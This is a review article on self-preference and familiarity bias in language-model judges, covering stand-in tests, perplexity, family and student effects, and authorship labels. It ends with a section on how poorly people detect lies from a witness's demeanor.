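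Qwen2.5-7B's result on AlpacaEval is typical of what the objection predicts. On 2,261 comparisons in which its own answer was worse, it chose that answer with an average probability of 37.6 percent. The older method would count all of this as unearned self-preference. But the model chose the stand-ins with a probability of 32.7 percent, only 4.9 points less, so about seven-eighths of the apparent bias was a general tendency to choose worse answers. The remaining eighth is small, but with so many comparisons it is very unlikely to be chance.

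On the same task, Gemma-2-9b chose its own worse answers at a similar rate, 43.5 percent, but chose the stand-ins only 20.6 percent of the time. The difference of 22.9 points, estimated from 324 comparisons, is more than half the original rate. We therefore can't tell from a raw rate of around 40 percent whether a judge is making errors or favoring its own answers.

The DBG score can be just as misleading. The next table compares it with the surplus for three Qwen2.5 models judging AlpacaEval answers against Llama-3.1-70B.

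| Judge | DBG score | Chose its own worse answer | Chose the stand-in | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +41.7 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +2.1 | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +2.6 | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model was guessing, since it chose the worse answer half the time whether or not that answer was its own. Its very high DBG score therefore reflects its weakness as a judge. The two larger models chose the worse answer far less often, but when they did, it was disproportionately their own. Using larger judges is still sound advice because they make fewer mistakes, but their low DBG scores are poor evidence that they are impartial.

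Roytburg and colleagues also argue from how certain the judges were. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when a judge is split evenly between two answers and zero when it is sure. Across their experiments, a judge's entropy in comparisons that included its own worse answer correlated closely (0.85) with its entropy in comparisons that included a stand-in. They take this as a sign that hard questions cause the uncertainty, whoever wrote the answer. This argument is weaker than the subtraction because entropy doesn't show which answer the judge favors. A judge that chooses its own answer with 70 percent probability in one comparison and the stand-in with 30 percent probability in the other has the same entropy in both.

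### What the 89.6 percent measures

The best-known figure from this research, 89.6 percent, has more than one meaning in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* According to the abstract, about half of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, and these cover 89.6 percent of all the self-preference. The introduction nearly reverses this, attributing an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. In the lay summary on the conference page, 89.6 percent is the share of reported instances in which true self-preference is absent.

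The paper's results support the claim as its introduction states it. Of the 54 combinations of a judge and a task, 50 don't involve news summaries. In those 50, subtracting the stand-in rate reduces the unearned self-preference by an average of 89.6 percent. Including the other four raises the average to 93.5 percent. The results don't support the abstract's version, because the significant results contain only a little over half of the original self-preference. They don't support the lay summary's version either, because 28 of the 54 results show a surplus reliably above zero. In 21 of the 54, the surplus is zero or negative.

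Averaging percentages also makes the objection look somewhat stronger than it is. Llama-3.2-3B chose its own worse answers to the knowledge questions 18.7 percent of the time and the stand-ins 31.3 percent. Subtracting the second rate from the first counts as a 167 percent reduction, which offsets results in which much of the preference remained. Across all 50 results, the average preference falls from about 39 percentage points to about 5. In the 28 significant results, the average remaining preference is about 10 points. So most of what earlier researchers measured as unearned self-preference was general error, but about half of the judge-and-task combinations retain a preference large enough to affect close decisions.

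### Small differences in story feedback

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) also found little favoritism. The researchers trained small language models to comment on short stories and used three larger models to choose the more constructive of two comments. Each judge came from the same family as one of the small models. To check for family preference, the researchers took the win rate each of these small models received from the judge in its own family and subtracted the average win rate it received from the other two judges.

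The Gemma judge favored its relative by 3.8 percentage points and the Llama judge by 2.6, while the Qwen judge rated its relative 2.8 points lower than the others did. The judges differed by as much over unrelated models. The Gemma judge, for example, rated the Llama model 5.1 points lower than the other judges did. With only three families, differences of this size, in both directions, look like ordinary disagreement between judges. Awuni and colleagues, by contrast, found a preference for relatives in all four families they tested, including Qwen. The two results are compatible if family preference is usually a few points and varies with the task. Stahl and colleagues had larger models judge smaller relatives, so their result is also weak evidence about how a judge treats its own text.

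### Where a preference remains

General judging error does not easily explain which judges kept a surplus. On the knowledge questions, the surplus of the Qwen2.5 models grew with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 to 19.3 points at 72 billion. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest surplus on that task, at 23.3 points. These large models were among the more accurate judges in the earlier experiments, so they should have shown the smallest surpluses if error were the only cause. However, the counts are small because strong models fail few questions. Qwen2.5-72B's result comes from 50 failed examples on the knowledge questions and only 20 on mathematics, where its surplus was 20 points. The pattern also varies by task, as Llama-3.3-70B showed no surplus on mathematics.

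A surplus could still come from a blind spot, which might also explain GPT-5's leniency toward its own faulty programs. A judge that worked out 12 when the right answer is 15 may accept 12 again when judging, but it has no such reason to accept a stand-in's answer of 9. The judge would then show a surplus just by being consistent.

Roytburg and colleagues ran a version of the test that removes this explanation, using only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the mathematics, knowledge and programming questions, a surplus of about 13 points remained for Llama-3.3-70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. For the other eight judges, it was zero or negative. Because the conclusions were the same, these three large models were favoring how their own answers were worked out or worded. This is the paper's best evidence against its own headline claim,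 although the researchers present it mainly as a check that their method is sound.

The test also doesn't account for how badly an answer lost to the reference, so the stand-ins may be better or worse than the judge's own answer. GPT-4 chose its own worse news summaries about 48 percent of the time and the stand-ins about 68 percent, but those stand-ins came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better. If so, the difference in quality would hide any preference GPT-4 had for its own summaries. Roytburg and colleagues answer that judges and their stand-ins had similar win rates across all their experiments, with a correlation of 0.85. This makes a large mismatch unlikely on average, but it doesn't rule one out for a particular judge.

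The surplus depends on how closely the stand-in's style matches the judge's. If a judge likes numbered steps and uses them in its own answers, a stand-in written as a paragraph will do worse, and the surplus will include the judge's taste in layout. If the stand-in also has numbered steps, the subtraction removes that taste entirely. The subtraction could also remove a family preference when the stand-in comes from the judge's own family, although leaving out such stand-ins changed the average surplus by only about 0.3 points.

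For the same reason, the test can't measure a preference for AI writing over human writing. An AI model wrote every stand-in, so a judge that favors AI prose in general will favor the stand-ins too, and the subtraction cancels the preference. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the results of Laurito and colleagues. Guessing can't explain those results either, because a judge that guessed would have chosen the AI-written product descriptions only half the time.

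### A test on current models

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, which is old by the standards of late 2026. The newest judge that Roytburg and colleagues tested, Llama 4 Scout, kept a surplus of 6.5 points on reading-comprehension questions, while two older models had none on the same task. The medical study by Ansari and colleagues used much stronger judges, all of which ranked their own answers higher than the rest of the panel did. Nobody has run the stand-in test on those models, however.

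The medical study still lacked an outside standard. Blind rankings by physicians could provide one and settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol preferred its own answers because they were better. If physicians rank those answers at about 1.7 on average, as Sol did, Sol's ranking was right and the other judges' were wrong. If physicians rank them at about 4.7, as the other judges did, better work can't explain Sol's preference.

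Researchers could use the same rankings for the stand-in test. For each judge, they would select questions on which the physicians preferred a competitor's answer to the judge's own. For each question, they would then find a stand-in, a third model's answer that the physicians had rated about as low as the judge's, preferably one of similar length with the same clinical recommendation. The judge would compare each of the two weaker answers with the competitor's, in both orders. Suppose Sol chose its own weaker answers 60 percent of the time. If it also chose the stand-ins about 60 percent of the time, judging error would explain why it rated its own work so highly. If it chose the stand-ins 35 percent of the time, it would have a 25-point preference for its own answers that neither quality nor general error explains.

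Such a test would need far more failures than the 20 behind Qwen2.5-72B's mathematics result. If the difference between the two choices typically varies by about 50 points from one question to the next, measuring the surplus to within five points takes roughly 400 questions per judge. The 620 questions that Ansari and colleagues collected might be enough for models whose answers physicians often rank below a competitor's, but would probably be too few for Claude Opus 5, whose answers the other judges placed first.

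## The case that judges reward familiar text, whoever wrote it

If AI judges score text higher because it is predictable to them, they should favor answers from related models as well as their own, and perhaps text by people who write like a model. Researchers have weighed this explanation against two others: that the judge recognizes its own writing, and that its assumptions about the author, for instance from a label, affect its scores.

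### Recognizing its own summaries

Recognition was the first explanation that researchers tested in detail. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. To measure self-recognition, they showed a model an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and asked which it had written. To measure self-preference, they asked which was better. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the results, because order could change a model's preference. Llama 2 reversed its preference on 89 percent of pairs when the summaries changed places, and GPT-4 did so on 25 percent.

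GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The other two models also did better than chance overall, but Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the GPT models. All three found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, and preferred their own most strongly when the alternative was human. When shown only one summary, only GPT-4 did clearly better than chance, and even GPT-4 usually denied having written its own summaries. The ability also varies with the task. In an earlier test with short fables, which Panickssery and colleagues cite, GPT-4 did worse than chance.

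The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training each finished model further on a small set of examples from 500 articles so that it could pick out its own summaries. Both became more than 90 percent accurate. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, including when the models were trained on one collection of articles and tested on the other.

This pattern suggests that recognition causes preference, but Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence as initial. They ruled out the possibility that training had made the models write better summaries, since judges slightly preferred the old ones. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and these models' recognition and preference scores fell on the same line. But the models trained to recognize their own summaries could have carried over a habit from that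 training. They were rewarded for answering "1" or "2" according to which summary was their own, and the question about quality required the same kind of answer. If they applied the same habit there, the rise in self-preference is little evidence about ordinary judges.

The study also had no human ratings of the summaries, so it could not distinguish favoritism from a preference for better summaries. The later stand-in test by Roytburg and colleagues did not resolve this for GPT-4, because the stand-ins may have been better summaries.

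### What perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so it can also measure how well it would have predicted text that someone else wrote. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a single number:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first word, p₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on for all *n* words. (Models work with pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.) Suppose a model reads "proficient in Excel" in a resume and gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The product is 0.16 and the perplexity about 1.8. It then reads "good with Excel" and gives the words 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4. The product is 0.01 and the perplexity about 4.6, as if the model had been choosing among four or five equally likely words each time. Both phrases make the same claim about the applicant,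 but a judge that rewards low perplexity will prefer the first.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a preference for familiar text in ratings of summaries and called it familiarity bias. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, then tested whether it could explain self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with replies from two models and a person's verdict on which was better. Of the eight judges, GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference. Its verdict matched people's 94.5 percent of the time when they had preferred its own reply, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they had preferred the other model's.

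Wataoka and colleagues calculated perplexity for the six judges whose probabilities they could obtain. They grouped the pairs by how much more predictable one reply was than the other, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each reply. Most judges favored the more predictable reply, and four did so more strongly than people did. They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own reply from those that did not. For four of the six judges, a reply that was more predictable by a given amount won about equally often in both groups. To all six judges, their own replies were more predictable than other models' replies. The researchers concluded that self-preference exists because judges prefer familiar text.

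The comparison with human voters makes this better evidence than a plain correlation, because it accounts for the possibility that predictable replies are also good. But OpenAI did not release the probabilities for GPT-4, so the analysis leaves out the judge with the largest self-preference. One of the remaining judges, oasst-pythia-12b, doesn't fit the theory well. It rewarded predictable text more than people did, and its own replies were predictable to it, yet it slightly underrated them. Other influences on a verdict must therefore be able to outweigh familiarity. Models wrote all of the replies, so the study doesn't show whether judges also reward predictable prose written by people.

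### Models from the same family

If familiarity drives the preference, a judge should also favor text by other models in its family. Awuni and colleagues found that preference in all four model families they tested. They also measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. Answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families (lower means more predictable).

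The researchers then tested how much of the family preference was associated with this difference. After they adjusted for quality, length and style, the odds that a judge supported an answer were about 35 percent higher if the answer came from the judge's own family. When they also adjusted for predictability, the figure fell to about 12 percent, a reduction of 61 percent on the scale they used. They warn that this doesn't mean familiarity causes 61 percent of the preference, because some common factor could make an answer both more predictable to a judge and better in that judge's view. The remaining preference was small but unlikely to be due to chance.

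Other studies find family preference in only some judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that some judges systematically rated models of their own family higher, and Philipp (2026), in *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution*, found the same in medical evaluation regardless of language. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation with judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the effect was concentrated in the Google judge and was negligible or uncertain in the other two. That study compared each judge with the other two, so it could not detect a preference that all three shared, such as one for phrasing typical of language models.

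People can show a similar preference. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of answers to health questions, calculated how the odds of a higher rating changed when the evaluator and the author were of the same kind. The odds were 2.65 times as high when humans rated human answers, 1.66 times as high when Gemini rated its own family, and 1.23 times as high when GPT-5 did the same. MedGemma, a medical model, rated its own family lower. The human figure may partly reflect better answers, but it is a reason not to assume that human readers are neutral when their ratings are the standard for AI judges.

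### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can be alike without being related. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured likeness by how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

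Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of five-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 percent of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 1 percent, so they would agree on 65 percent by chance. If they agree on 82.5 percent, that is 17.5 points above chance out of a possible 35, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

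The researchers asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once with answer options and once without. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing an answer key. All nine marked more answers correct when they came from models similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and the share of answers marked correct was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 percent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41 percent.

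Goel and colleagues compare this to human interviewers' preference for candidates with similar knowledge and traits. However, the result is better evidence of shared blind spots than of a preference for familiar prose, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will accept it in any wording. The result still matters to anyone who hopes to avoid self-preference by choosing a judge from another company, especially since the researchers also found that errors are more alike among more capable models.

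### Models trained on the judge's text

Developers often train a small model, called a student, on text that a larger model wrote. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether the larger model favors its student. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two small models on each set of answers, so copies of the same model differed only in whose text they had learned from. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two sets of everyday and difficult requests.

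The researchers' score measures how far a student's win rate according to its own teacher exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60 percent of its contests according to its own teacher and 40 percent according to its rival's, the average is 50 percent, the excess is 10 points, and the score is 20 percent. The final score averages the two students' scores. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6 percent with one small model and 27.9 percent with the other. For students of Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4 and 21.9 percent. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, perhaps because those two teachers judge similarly.

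Among the student models of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the training text.

| Who wrote the student's training text | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model that had learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family and series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family but another series | 2.8% |

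The judges could not have knowingly favored their students, because they could not identify their students' answers. When asked whether a student of theirs had written an answer, they were right between 41 and 53 percent of the time, and they did no better when choosing between two answers. The students' answers did contain traces of their teachers, however. A small program trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

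Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove the original style, layout or wording, one at a time, while keeping the meaning. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, changing the style lowered the score from 17.5 percent to 9.0, changing the layout lowered it to 9.8, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2. For students of Llama and Gemini, changing the style or layout lowered the score by about four points, while changing the wording made almost no difference. Rewriting may also have blurred real differences in quality, but the results suggest that judges respond to familiar rhythm, tone and layout as well as familiar wording.

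### Length in clinical answers

Text from different AI models can share traits such as length. *The Unreliable Judges* compared 71 human experts with six language models as evaluators of free-text clinical answers. The models showed a strong self-preference, but neither they nor the experts could reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written an answer. Longer answers and those with a more varied vocabulary got higher scores from the models, but not from the experts.

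The study also tested whether length caused the higher scores. The researchers located a signal for verbosity in a model's internal activity and altered it. Based on how the scores changed, they called verbosity a major cause of the bias. In a second test, they shuffled the answers so that each appeared under the wrong question. Only the long answers kept their high scores. Such an evaluator will prefer longer AI text to a doctor's brief note even without information about who wrote either.

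Not every judge rewards length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models favored the longer answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little length bias across 21 judges under a single set of instructions for comparing pairs. Length can therefore explain some of particular judges' self-preference, but it is a poor general explanation.

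### Story plans without a writing style

Chae and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean research university, had ten models make story plans by choosing from the same ready-made sentences, which removed differences in writing style. Each model made 30 plans, and in the first experiment the judges did not know which model had made each one. The plans still differed enough that a simple program, which compared each plan with the most similar others, identified the right model 50.7 percent of the time, five times the rate of guessing.

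Seven of the ten judges gave their own plans higher average scores than other models' plans, but the differences that were unlikely to be chance went both ways. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rated their own plans higher, by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the seven-point scale. Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models rated theirs lower, by 0.7 and 0.9 points. To separate these differences from quality and strictness, the researchers fitted the model

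score = baseline + own-plan effect + judge's strictness + maker's skill + quality of the plan

Across all ten judges, the apparent preference for their own plans was 0.18 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was 0.003 points, with a margin of error of about 0.05. Those two judges gave most plans similar scores, so the apparent preference probably came from their failure to tell good plans from weak ones.

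Some judges may still have favored their own plans while others marked theirs down. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, the average was again indistinguishable from zero, but individual judges typically differed from that average by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

Chae and colleagues treat the result as evidence against the familiarity theory. They argue that each model has characteristic choices, so its own plans should have been the most familiar to it and should have scored higher. But Wataoka and colleagues' theory concerns predictable wording, and here every model chose from the same shuffled sentences, which the experimenters supplied. A model that often picks a sentence about a haunted lighthouse does not necessarily find its words easier to predict. The experiment removed most of what could make a text familiar, and the average preference disappeared,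 which the familiarity theory also predicts.

### The effect of "your own selection"

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues labeled each plan with its source, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of plans, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had rated almost equally when the source was hidden. The judge then rated each plan alone, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model".

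The same plans averaged about 4.9 points when labeled as the judge's own and about 4.5 when labeled as another model's. All ten judges gave higher scores to plans labeled as their own. The gap was larger for originality (0.53 points) than for coherence (0.29). Who actually made the plan made no difference, as expected, because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own earlier scores.

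Compared with their ratings of unlabeled plans, six judges gave higher scores to plans labeled as their own and lower scores to plans labeled as another language model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores for "own" plans without reliably lowering the others. GPT-5.5's apparent favoritism came entirely from lower scores for plans labeled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label, but the drop was larger for "another language model".

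The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The label's effect on these realistic documents was therefore fairly small, and its direction depended on which quality was being scored.

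In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, naming the authors did not increase the judges' bias. The kind of label may explain the difference. A model name carries a reputation. In an earlier experiment that Chae and colleagues cite, the name Claude raised scores while the name Gemini lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. A model may also not recognize a product name as its own, whereas the label "your own selection" is unambiguous.

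### Recognition, familiarity and belief

Of the three explanations, belief about authorship has the clearest causal evidence, because the same plan received different scores when only the label changed. But an AI evaluator that reads resumes or essays rarely gets such a label. Belief could then affect its verdict only if it recognized the author from the text, and the evidence that this happens in ordinary judging is weak. GPT-4 had some ability to recognize its own summaries, but judges favored their students without being able to identify them, and the clinical evaluators favored AI answers without reliably identifying them.

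Familiarity fits more of the findings. It can explain why judges favor relatives and students, and why the judges in the product-description experiments favored AI text about equally whether or not they had written it. It also fits the finding that the average preference disappeared when every model used the same sentences. But most of the evidence for it is correlational. Awuni and colleagues point out that a direct test would change how predictable a text is without changing its quality. The rewriting by Li and colleagues only approximates this.

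A general preference for familiar text may not be the whole explanation either. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had models choose between answers that two other AI judges had scored almost equally. They estimated each model's general stylistic preferences from pairs that did not include its own answers, then subtracted those preferences. Several of the strongest models still had a pronounced self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues likewise found that three large models preferred their own wrong answers to other models' answers with the same mistake. Either recognition or familiarity could produce these results, since a model's own answer is also the one most predictable to it.

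The causes can also work together. Many AI-text detectors rely on perplexity, and a judge might use the same cue, treating very predictable text as its own and scoring it as if it were labeled "your own selection". When a developer asks a model to assess and revise its own draft, the instruction identifies the draft as the model's own, and the wording is also familiar, so both could raise the score.

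These experiments provide little evidence on whether familiarity also helps people who write like a model without using one, because models wrote nearly all the text in the tests of predictability. A direct test would use resumes that people wrote without AI and that recruiters consider equally good, and check whether AI judges choose the more predictable ones.

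## How far demeanor can be trusted as evidence

People also judge what someone says partly by how they say it. The best-documented example is in court, where many legal systems treat a witness's demeanor as evidence of honesty. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades, and their results are relevant to any evaluator that watches or listens to people, and to the human ratings used as a standard for AI.

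### Why courts want to see a witness

*Demeanor* (Wellborn, 1991) traces several rules of American law to the belief that ordinary people judge honesty better when they can watch the witness. The rules include the requirement of live testimony, the limits on hearsay (reports of what someone said outside court) and a defendant's right to confront the prosecution's witnesses. California's evidence code lists demeanor first among the matters that bear on truthfulness. American immigration law also gives it weight, according to *Unmasking Demeanor* (Simon-Kerr, 2020).

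The same belief long led appeal judges, who usually work from a transcript, to defer to the trial judge, who had seen the witnesses. In the speech *Would you believe it?*, UK Supreme Court justice Leggatt (2022) quotes a 1919 ruling that a witness's hesitations and even "the turns of an eyelid" leave impressions that print cannot reproduce. Leggatt agrees, but asks whether those impressions are a reliable guide to honesty.

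The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. N.S.* (2012) contains a fuller modern defense of demeanor as evidence. N.S., a Muslim woman who had accused two men of sexual assault, wanted to testify in a niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes visible. One of the men argued that the veil would hamper cross-examination and make it harder to assess her credibility. The majority agreed that seeing a witness's face is strongly connected to a fair trial. A cross-examiner who notices a look of uncertainty can pursue it with another question. The majority also quoted a New Zealand judge on witnesses who start calmly and then gabble, sweat or stare at their feet when a particular question comes. This is a better argument than the claim that liars look shifty, because it relies on changes in a witness's own behavior and doesn't assume that all liars look alike.

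The majority also relied on the burden of proof. No expert had testified about the value of seeing a face, and the only evidence on record was a four-page unpublished review suggesting that untrained people can't detect lies from facial cues. The majority held that this was too little to displace a long-standing common law assumption, and gave heavy weight to the risk of convicting an innocent person.

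### How often people spot a lie

Much better evidence was already available in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 observers judged whether 4,435 speakers were lying. In a typical experiment, 41 observers each judged 16 strangers, who each spoke for just under a minute. Usually half of the statements were lies. The observers had no lie detector and no special training from the experimenters.

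In experiments, people judging whether others were lying were right 54 percent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 percent. They correctly classified about 61 percent of truths but only about 47 percent of lies, because they tended to believe people. The result was stable across experiments, and fewer than one in seven had an average accuracy above 60 percent. Police officers and others with relevant experience did no better than anyone else.

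Bond and DePaulo later checked whether a few observers were much more skilled than average. Leggatt reports that in 88 studies, the gap between the best and the worst observer averaged 44.38 percentage points, and chance alone would have produced 44.18, so an observer with an impressive score was probably lucky.

Leggatt describes the 54 percent as the accuracy of judgments from demeanor, but most of the observers also heard what the speakers said. Demeanor looks less reliable when the observers are grouped by what they saw and heard.

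| What observers had | Statements they believed | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Sound only | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Picture and sound | 56.3% | 54.0% |

Observers who had only a silent picture did almost no better than chance. In experiments that compared the media directly, people who read a transcript did about as well as people who saw and heard the speaker, so the face seems to add very little to the words.

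Bond and DePaulo nevertheless warn against dismissing people's ability to detect lies. They also measured accuracy as the difference between the average honesty ratings of truths and lies, divided by the standard deviation. The result was about 0.4, which is larger than roughly 60 percent of the effects that social psychologists study. So people can do slightly better than chance. But the percentage of correct judgments is more informative for a court, which must decide about one witness at a time.

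### One hundred witnesses

If 100 witnesses testify and 20 of them lie, then at the rates Bond and DePaulo found, an observer would identify about 9 of the liars (47 percent) and wrongly disbelieve about 31 of the 80 honest witnesses (39 percent). More than three-quarters of the witnesses the observer disbelieved would be telling the truth.

The observer also believes about 59 witnesses, of whom about 11 are lying. So the chance that a witness is lying is 20 percent before the verdict, 23 percent if the observer suspects her, and 18 percent if the observer believes her. Someone who believed all 100 witnesses would be right 80 times, compared with about 58 for this observer.

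The example assumes that rates from experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths also apply when lies are rarer. An observer who expects few lies might accuse fewer people, which would protect honest witnesses but let more liars through. In the experiments, groups that caught more lies generally misjudged more truths, which suggests that the groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were.

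### Weak cues and wrong beliefs

People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs. The first explanation seems plausible at first. According to Leggatt, when researchers asked almost 5,000 people in 75 countries how they could tell that someone was lying, nearly two-thirds said that liars avoid eye contact. Levine (2018) points out that such beliefs are found across cultures, religions and languages.

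Common beliefs about how liars behave have little basis in fact. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 kinds of behavior relate to lying. Many had only a weak link to lying or no discernible one, and the correlation for eye contact was close to zero. Liars did tend to be tenser, tell less compelling stories and give fewer details. But the correlation between detail and lying was only −0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one, so judging people by how much detail they give would misclassify many liars and many honest people. Even these links may be overstated, because simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* showed that selective publication and small studies could have greatly inflated many of the published figures.

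Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations against each other. They first compared speakers' behavior with observers' verdicts in 153 samples to find out which cues people actually use. Observers tended to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Eye contact, the sign people mention most, correlated only weakly with their verdicts (−0.15). Observers also reasonably suspected speakers who gave few details. People's intuitions were thus better than their stated beliefs.

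The researchers then used the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik that treats cues as a lens between the observer and the truth. In its simplest form, the model is

accuracy ≈ strength of the cues × consistency of the observer × match

Accuracy is the correlation between the observer's verdicts and actual lying. It is the product of three factors: how well the cues can predict lying, how well the same cues predict the observer's verdicts, and how closely the observer's use of the cues matches the best use of them. If these are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy is about 0.22, which is close to what Bond and DePaulo found. Teaching the observer exactly which cues matter would raise the third factor to 1, but accuracy would rise only to 0.24. If liars and honest people behaved differently enough to double the first factor, accuracy would double to 0.43.

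Hartwig and Bond found that the cues people use to judge whether someone is lying very closely match the cues that predict lying. They therefore attribute most of people's failure to detect lies to weak cues. They conclude that teaching people the right signs will help less than finding ways to make liars and honest people behave differently. An interviewer might ask for details that only someone who was present could give.

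### Honest-looking liars

Weak cues do harm when observers rely on them heavily. According to Leggatt, in Bond and DePaulo's later analysis, whether a speaker looked honest affected the verdict more than twice as much as whether the speaker was telling the truth.

Experiments by the psychologist Timothy Levine show how strong this effect can be. Observers had associated honesty with a confident, friendly and engaged manner, and dishonesty with hesitation, fidgeting, averted eyes and an uncertain tone. The signs in each group usually appeared together. Levine then chose recorded interviews with honest people who looked honest, honest people who looked dishonest, and liars of both kinds.

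Observers judging whether someone was lying were typically right 70 to 80 percent of the time when the speaker's manner matched the truth, but only 30 to 40 percent of the time when it didn't. In one experiment, US government agents with training in lie detection reached 96 percent with speakers whose manner matched the truth, but honest-looking liars fooled the most experienced agents 85 percent of the time. Levine picked these speakers for their striking manner, so the figures don't show how often ordinary speakers mislead people. They suggest that training can make someone more sensitive to demeanor without making them better at detecting lies.

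Levine argues that people do better to consider what a speaker says, any evidence that could confirm or contradict it, and the context. Two experiments that Wellborn describes support the advice to consider what a speaker says. In 1968, Maier and Thurber had people judge from interviews whether a student had secretly altered an exam paper. Those who read or heard the interviews were right about 77 percent of the time, and those who watched them were right only 58 percent of the time. The students were acting, so they may not have lied as real liars do. In 1979, Hocking and colleagues used real lies, told by criminal justice students who believed that their performance would affect their references. On factual questions, observers were right 62.5 percent of the time with only a transcript, 63.7 percent with sound and a full picture, and 46.7 percent with only a silent picture.

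Content is thus a better guide than demeanor, but readers of a transcript still misjudged more than a third of the statements. Outside evidence can help much more in judging whether a statement is true. For example, a phone record can contradict a witness's claim that he was at home, however calmly he makes it.

### People whose manner misleads

Some honest people are misjudged more often than others because they regularly behave in ways that observers associate with lying. In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2022) found that observers who watched recorded interviews rated autistic adults as more deceptive and less credible than non-autistic adults. The researchers had expected particular behaviors, such as averted eyes or a flat expression, to explain the difference, but those behaviors did not explain it. Observers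 seemed to react to the overall impression. Practicing eye contact alone therefore won't solve the problem for an autistic witness, and telling jurors to ignore eye contact may not solve it either.

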